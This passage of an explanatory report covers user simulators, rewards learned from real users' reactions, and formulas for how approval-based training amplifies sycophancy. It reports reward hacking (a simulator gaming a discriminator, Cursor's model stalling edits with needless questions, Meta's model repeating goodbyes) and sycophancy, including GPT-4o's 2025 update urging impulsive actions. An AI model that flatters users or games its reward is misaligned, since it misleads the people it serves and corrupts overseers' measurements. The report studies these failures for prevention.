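| User | Request covered | Natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
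| Suh and colleagues' simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

With a fixed discriminator, only 7.8% of the simulator's conversations were valid. Without any reward for naturalness, 20.7% were valid, so the gameable reward was worse than none. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's conversations can still recognise them easily. Its average estimate of the chance that a conversation was real fell from 25% before reinforcement learning to 9% afterwards, so by this measure the simulator had become less natural.

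Zhu and colleagues limited the same kind of gaming by training in rounds. They built a simulator from conversations with a mental health chatbot and trained a discriminator to judge how realistic each session looked after every user message. For the two messages that made a session look least realistic, they had the simulator write eight alternatives and used DPO to train it to prefer the most convincing one. They began the next round by training a new discriminator. Because each round used a fixed set of preferences, the simulator couldn't keep adapting to one discriminator. After three rounds, its conversations were much harder to tell from real ones.

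### Whether the gains carry over to people

Suh and colleagues ran the clearest test of how the simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using the same judges and settings but different simulated users. One simulated user was a prompted model, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

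Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants at once, choosing the better reply at each turn. The first two columns of the table give the judges' scores out of 100 when each assistant talked to a simulated user. The third column shows how often each assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations, and the fourth shows how often it did so in the study with people.

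| Training | Score with prompted user | Score with fine-tuned user | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| With prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| With fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted user simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained model. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with both simulators and with people, who preferred it to the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time. Testing an assistant with a simulator it hasn't trained with could therefore give an early warning of gains that won't carry over to people.

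Making the prompted user more realistic, by starting from real opening messages and adding personalities such as an impatient user, raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 55.4% to 61.3%. Using a larger model to play the prompted user gave no significant further gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. The difference between the two kinds of training was greatest in creative writing and other open-ended tasks, and was not significant in maths and coding.

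Phan and colleagues found a similar advantage for realistic simulators. Assistants trained with theirs averaged 29.5 on the UserRL tasks, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held with all nine test users, none of which was used in training, but all were language models.

Assistants trained with prompted users can still do well with people. CollabLLM, which trained with one, did well in its user study, though participants rated a single assistant instead of comparing two side by side. Qian and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model also trained with a prompted user. In the guessing game, it made 32 correct guesses out of 41 with people as the user, compared with 23 with GPT-4o. This is probably largely because people gave more helpful hints than GPT-4o, whose replies were brief. Only five people took part, according to Pranav M R and colleagues.

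The image assistant provides stronger evidence, since it too was trained only with a prompted user. In a study, 76 people each saw a photograph, described it and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. The table compares the averages for the trained and untrained assistants. The last row shows how much closer the final image was to the photograph than an image made from the participant's first description, measured as a change in cosine similarity (1 is the closest possible match).

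| Average per image | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Improvement in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant nearly doubled the improvement, though the absolute difference was small. Participants answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but the questions and answers were longer. The task was also unusually well defined because participants could look at the target image throughout, whereas people who ask for help with an essay often work out what they want along the way.

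A prompted user may have been good enough here because the reward compared the final description with details known in advance, so the simulated user only had to supply accurate facts. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, judges scored the whole conversation, which gave the assistant more opportunity to benefit from an unrealistic user's habits.

People also differed from the simulated users in when they stopped. The impatient simulated user had a random limit, regardless of how good the questions were, whereas people stopped earlier with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, and that future simulators could base patience on how much important information is still missing.

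## Rewards from the reactions of real users

Developers of a deployed assistant can observe real users instead of simulating them. Some users rate a reply with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji. Many more react without meaning to rate anything, for example by copying the answer, complaining, rephrasing the question, or leaving and coming back the next day. A developer can turn any of these reactions into a reward, usually by training a model to predict the reaction.

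Data from users' reactions is cheap, grows with use, and comes from the people the assistant is meant to serve. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities.

But most users never react. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the rubric reward described earlier) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that clicks and copies provide no reliable negative examples, since a user may like an answer and do nothing. Some replies also attract more reactions than others of the same quality. Suppose 90% of users are happy with a correct answer about South Africa's president, but only one in 1,000 of those happy users sends a heart. A warm goodbye pleases only 60% of users, but one in 100 of those sends a heart. The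 goodbye then gets 6 hearts per 1,000 replies and the answer gets 0.9, so a model trained to predict hearts will score the goodbye higher.

### Love reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts a person gave on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still using the assistant in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. These are only correlations, and people who already like the assistant may both send hearts and come back.

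Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, oversampling messages with hearts so that they made up 10% of the set. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict, from up to ten turns of conversation and a reply, the probability that the reply would get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. It also predicted the effect of new versions of the assistant well. Across ten versions, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests.

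Han and colleagues then used this score as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on trained raters' judgements. They sampled four replies to each prompt and trained the model on the best one, with a KL penalty. They fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the love reward. The team tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

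| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a Bradley-Terry score mean little because the score has no natural zero. A drop of 0.25 points, however, means a rater would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time, and a drop of 0.07 points means about 52%.

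Most of the visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

The model also learned to end conversations. People often send a heart as a closing gesture, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one as the average message. With a love weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both love-trained versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the original. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The original reply ended by asking what was on their mind, while the reply with the higher love score offered a list of resources. CollabLLM's reward, which depended on the rest of the conversation, had encouraged questions.

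Han and colleagues found that the love reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and considered it useful mainly for improving tone. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send hearts after a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to offset this bias. The published results do not show whether the versions trained with the love reward kept more users, although continued use was one reason for choosing hearts.

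Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on training chat models for engaging conversation, reports similar problems with models that predict a thumbs-up or whether the user will continue. Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor scores long answers above questions. Thumbs-ups also tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can be accurate by identifying the use rather than the quality of the reply. It can also score a reply highly because the user was in a good mood in earlier turns. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these predictors as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They now use them only to help rank sampled answers, which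 gives the policy less opportunity to exploit them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had judged this behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

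The update's changes included fresher data, new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the company thought they had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

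OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the reward weights or compare versions with and without the thumbs signal, a comparison Han and colleagues did make for hearts. The thumbs signal plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

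An A/B test based on user approval is a weak check on a model trained for user approval. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training reward and the test both favour a flattering model. A developer who tests a policy with the reward model used to train it has the same problem. Using such an A/B test to choose which version to release also adds some optimisation pressure towards pleasing users.

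OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new models early, and announce even subtle updates.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a model's replies, and people may return to an assistant because they depend on it rather than because it helps them. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a *New York Times* investigation reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, and the investigation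 linked OpenAI's strategy to worsening mental health crises among vulnerable users.

### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't. If the model says that Zuma was still president in 2020, the user might reply, "No, Ramaphosa took over in 2018." From this reply, a developer can learn both that the answer was bad and how to correct it.

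Estimates of how often users give such feedback depend on the definition. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also studied WildChat, but counted as feedback any message that refined the original request. By its figures, about 36% of follow-ups contained such feedback and fewer than 2% were praise.

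Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used these messages to train Llama-3.1-8B. When a follow-up contained feedback, the model revised its earlier answer to address it, and DPO trained the model to prefer the revision. The training prompt also included a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers had the Llama model write new versions of the assistant's turns, so the users' complaints were originally about ChatGPT's answers.

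A language model judge compared the trained and untrained models' answers with the original ChatGPT answers. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites that used the feedback raised it to 52.0%. In direct comparisons, ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

These gains depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a conventional reward model scored below the original, and applied further quality checks. Without this filtering, the gain on the judge's test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. User feedback therefore supplemented a reward model built from ordinary preference data.

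Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on the follow-ups themselves. They had a language model sort user reactions into five levels of satisfaction and discarded the neutral ones. This left 186,000 examples with labels from 1, for rejection, to 4, for explicit satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question could count as a 3, on the assumption that an engaged user is a satisfied one. The reward model estimates the probability that the label $y$ exceeds each of the first three levels, and the reward is

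$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is the expected label.

On a test where the worse answer often has the more attractive style, the 8-billion-parameter version picked the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, an older and more general test, where most of the conventional models did better and the best reached 95.1%. These results suggest that follow-up messages contain more information about correctness than Meta's hearts did, perhaps because people write to point out errors but send hearts to express a mood.

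Correcting a few labels had a large effect on safety. Users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter version preferred the refusal in 90.4% of the tests where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without them. But the corrections also reduced its accuracy at recognising when a request was harmless and deserved an answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

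Peng and colleagues used the 186,000-example reward to train Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on freshly sampled answers, which raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Using a conventional reward model instead raised it to 60.4. They did not try full reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how reliable the reward would be under stronger optimisation.

A model can also learn from a user's follow-up without turning it into a single score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to each token of its answer before and after it sees the user's next message. If the user points out a wrong date, the tokens of that date become less likely, and training discourages them. If the message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

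One message can also call for several changes. A user might correct a fact, ask for a comparison with cooking and request an unrelated poem. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split such messages into parts. The correction changes the model's default behaviour, and a separate component learns when an optional refinement, such as the cooking comparison, would suit a task. The poem doesn't affect training on the original request. Without this separation, a model could learn from one user's taste to add cooking comparisons to everyone's answers.

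Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, uses live user reactions to train its Composer model. In A/B tests, this reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and increased how often the model's edits stayed in the user's code by 2.28%. The company also found reward hacking. According to a summary on daily.dev, the model learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions, because users can't react badly to an edit it never makes. Meta's love reward instead led its model to ask fewer questions, because users usually gave a heart at the end of a conversation.

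### Whether the feedback is noise or information

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were more doubtful about follow-up messages. They found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests. In conversations from a site where people compare chatbots, many of the praised answers were responses to attempts to get around the model's safety training.

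They therefore focused on complaints. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to requests from WildChat, either from scratch or using the user's complaint, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate these answers. They then used GPT-4 to grade the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by researchers, and on the longer requests in WildBench.

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
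|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but did worse than writing from scratch on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

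Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, offer another explanation, that automatic judges miss the improvements. They took 1,000 real conversations with complaints that would apply to any user asking the same question. Two models then revised the criticised answers, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

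The researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the revision made without it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a judge without access to the complaint, preferred the fixed answer in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Revisions made without the complaint tended to change style more than content, and the judge seemed to favour such changes.

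The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these figures suggest. A language model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed with a human's only slightly more often than chance (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A model that has seen a complaint is also more likely to address it in a revision, whether or not the complaint was justified.

A controlled experiment avoids much of this difficulty. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted known errors into good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only inactive ones. Automated decisions about whether a revision had fixed the error agreed well with human ones, at 0.81. Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, and telling the model only that something was wrong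 also helped a little. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the judge preferred it just 54.6% of the time.

This supports the view that users notice problems a language model judge misses, and it casts some doubt on GPT-4's grades in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But it doesn't overturn their result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions without training a model on them. Mistral's drop of about 20 points on WildBench may reflect real harm as well as errors by the judge.

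### Thanks for an answer the user cannot check

Feedback is informative only about things the user can see. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with small Qwen3 models that worked on tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts users seemed to approve of. A separate model selected those attempts based on the users' reactions.

In an online shop, the simulated customers knew whether they had got the right product, but some responded politely to failure, saying things like "thank you so much for trying" before leaving. One version of the reaction reader classified this as approval, and three of five training runs collapsed after the first night, having learned from one to three such failures. Kongsilp then had the reader check first whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. With this check, it misclassified 1.0% of polite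 complaints and farewells after failures as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then did well for two weeks but declined later, when clear approval was too rare to provide many examples.

Reading customers' reactions more accurately did not help in a customer-service task where the customer couldn't see the database that recorded whether a booking had changed. Customers sincerely thanked the assistant for work it had not done, and 80% of the conversations selected for training were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. When the model trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded, its success rate still fell to 13%, so mistaken thanks may explain only part of the decline.

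Someone who asks a factual question is often in the same position as these customers. A user who believes that Zuma was president in 2020 may thank the model for agreeing, and that message doesn't reveal the error. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and otherwise using outcomes verified in other ways. For factual answers, this means keeping a fact-checker in the reward even when millions of users are rating the replies.

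## How optimising for approval increases agreement with false beliefs

Training a model for approval can make it more sycophantic if raters and users often approve of answers that endorse a false belief. OpenAI suspects that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had this effect in its 2025 update of GPT-4o. Researchers had raised the possibility years earlier. They have since measured how much approval depends on agreement, and worked out when training for approval makes a model agree more.

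### Early measurements

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote prompts in which a user describes their background and opinions, then asks for the model's view on a question of politics, philosophy or AI research. Large models tended to give the answer that matched the user's views. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, note that pretrained models already did this in Perez's experiment, and that RLHF neither added to it nor removed it. A blogger who reran part of the test on OpenAI's pretrained models in 2023 found little or no sycophancy.

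In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) examined which kinds of answers raters preferred. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

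For each of 266 misconceptions, the team then compared a correction with a sycophantic answer that was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a preference model. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the user's mistake usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored below it 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable at choosing the correction as the misconceptions got harder. These figures apply to unusually persuasive sycophancy, because a model's ordinary answers are rarely as persuasive as the best of 4,096 attempts.

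Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise texts that users said they liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude, the chosen answers repeated mistakes about poets less often. Raters' preference for agreement therefore doesn't determine whether training will make a model more or less likely to agree with users' mistakes.

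### A formula for the change in agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived an exact condition from the closed-form optimum of the RLHF objective. They write the optimisation pressure as β, but the formulas below write it as $1/\beta$, as earlier in this report.

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $g$ is the rate of agreement. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$, which is the average weight under the starting model. The rate of agreement after training is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w]/Z$. Subtracting the starting rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$, gives

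$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{Z}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,w)}{Z}.$$

Agreement rises if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average weight than its other answers, and falls if their average weight is lower. The same formula holds for any other behaviour $g$ might record, such as saying goodbye or using bullet points.

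Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about Zuma 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise. The reward model scores agreement 1.0 and a correction 0.5, and $1/\beta$ is 2. The weights are $e^2 = 7.39$ for agreement and $e^1 = 2.72$ for a correction, and $Z$ is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 = 4.12. After training, the model agrees with probability 0.3 × 7.39 / 4.12, or about 54%.

The covariance formula gives the same answer. When $g$ is always 0 or 1, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) = 0.98. Dividing by 4.12 gives a rise of 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%.

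### Weak pressure, strong pressure and confident models

When $1/\beta$ is small, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change in agreement is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0),$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards for agreeing and correcting. Only the averages matter, so weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic if agreement scores higher on average.

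Under strong optimisation pressure, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. Suppose that corrections always score 1.0 and agreeing answers usually score 0.5, but one agreeing answer in a hundred is so persuasive that it scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only about 0.53. With $1/\beta = 1$, agreement falls from 30% to 22%, but with $1/\beta = 4$ it rises to 93%. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which rare, excellent corrections reverse a drift towards agreement. Best-of-N selection behaves similarly, because with a larger $N$ the selected answer tends to come from higher in the starting model's range of scores.

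The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident enough to ignore the user's view is effectively safe from amplification, but this holds only while the pressure is moderate. The table uses the original rewards of 1.0 and 0.5.

| Agreement before training | 1/β = 2 | 1/β = 5 | 1/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
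| 30% | 54% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 60% |

### How raters' bias reaches the reward model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in pairs where one answer agrees and the other corrects, since only these pairs show how raters value agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and there is unlimited data, this bias equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. A gap of 0.5, as in the worked example, corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer just 62% of the time.

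Because the bias is an average of log-odds, agreement can win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. If 90% of agreeing answers each win 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so servile that they win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of a correction.

When the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters imperfectly, the theory guarantees a reward gap only if the bias is large compared with the error. For instance, if all the relevant probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the reward model is off by 0.05 on average, the bias must exceed 0.56. The bias in the worked example would be too small to guarantee a gap.

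Direct measurements suggest that raters' bias towards agreement is fairly weak and varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three human preference datasets. They labelled whether each user's claim was valid, to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement. The last column shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter.

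| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But a reward model could still learn from those cases to reward agreement in general, and the researchers did not train models on the data to test this. Optimisation also amplifies a weak bias. In the HH-RLHF pairs that differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If they had the same preference when the user's belief was false, then by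 the formula agreement would rise from 30% to 47% at $1/\beta = 2$.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who shares the misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

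Replacing raters with a language model does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write judging rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second set. The difference at step 10 was 0.3 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because judges applying them were likely to favour sycophancy. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

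### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that prioritised accuracy. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers supporting the user had the higher average score.

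The researchers used these scores to predict how best-of-N selection would affect a different model's answers. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before.

The best-of-N result confirms the direction of the effect, but it is a fairly easy test because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The 30–40% figure is less certain, since the two sets of answers may have differed in tone as well as in agreement, and the reward models are small by current standards. Also, in one prompt template the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing would not be sycophantic.

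### Agreement that was there before preference training

The formula describes a change from a starting model, but does not explain why that model already agreed 30% of the time. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The table shows their rerun of Perez's opinion test, on which a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%.

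| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with false beliefs came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward in that stage isn't based on anyone's approval, so the increase needs another explanation.

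These results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' formula, which allows preference training to raise or lower agreement. They show that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these models. However, the models are small, and their preference training used DPO and a related method instead of reinforcement learning against a reward model. Larger models that had been trained on preferences also wrote much of their fine-tuning data, so human approval may have influenced them through this data.

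Yao and colleagues found that researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from partly because they have measured two behaviours under that name. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt included a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", even the pretrained models shifted towards it, and more so when the prompt attributed it to a professor. But when a user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answer. Every version with further training gave it up more often. In the Tülu 3 models this happened most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after DPO, while in OLMo 2 it became more common at every stage.

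This experiment also suggests that confidence protects a model only in some settings. When the wrong suggestion was in the original prompt, models seldom adopted it if they strongly favoured the right answer. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, most of the trained models gave up strongly and weakly held answers almost equally often. The OLMo 2 models changed their answers to all of the questions they had been surest of. A model can therefore be confident when asked a plain question and still have a high rate of agreement after the user objects, which is the rate that matters in the formula.

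### The smallest correction to the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement on a prompt is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 × log(7.39/2.72) = 0.5. This penalty lowers the reward for agreement from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as the reward for a correction, so the rate of agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model would otherwise have learned.

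The penalty holds agreement at its starting level but doesn't reduce it. It also doesn't change the mix of agreeing answers that the original reward would produce. In the example with rare, persuasive answers, a penalty of 0.85 at $1/\beta = 4$ brings agreement back from 93% to 30%. But the persuasive kind would grow from 1% of agreeing answers before training to more than 99%, so the user would be misled no more often than before, but much more convincingly.

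The researchers suggest a single penalty for all prompts that express a false belief, because calculating a separate one for every prompt would be impractical. The single penalty would hold average agreement steady, though agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

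The method also requires the training system to detect whether an answer endorses the user's belief and whether that belief is false, both of which are difficult. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. But a developer who could reliably identify false beliefs could also reward corrections directly, which is the aim of fact-checking rewards. The penalty would be most useful where a system can identify a false belief but can't assess everything else that makes an answer good.

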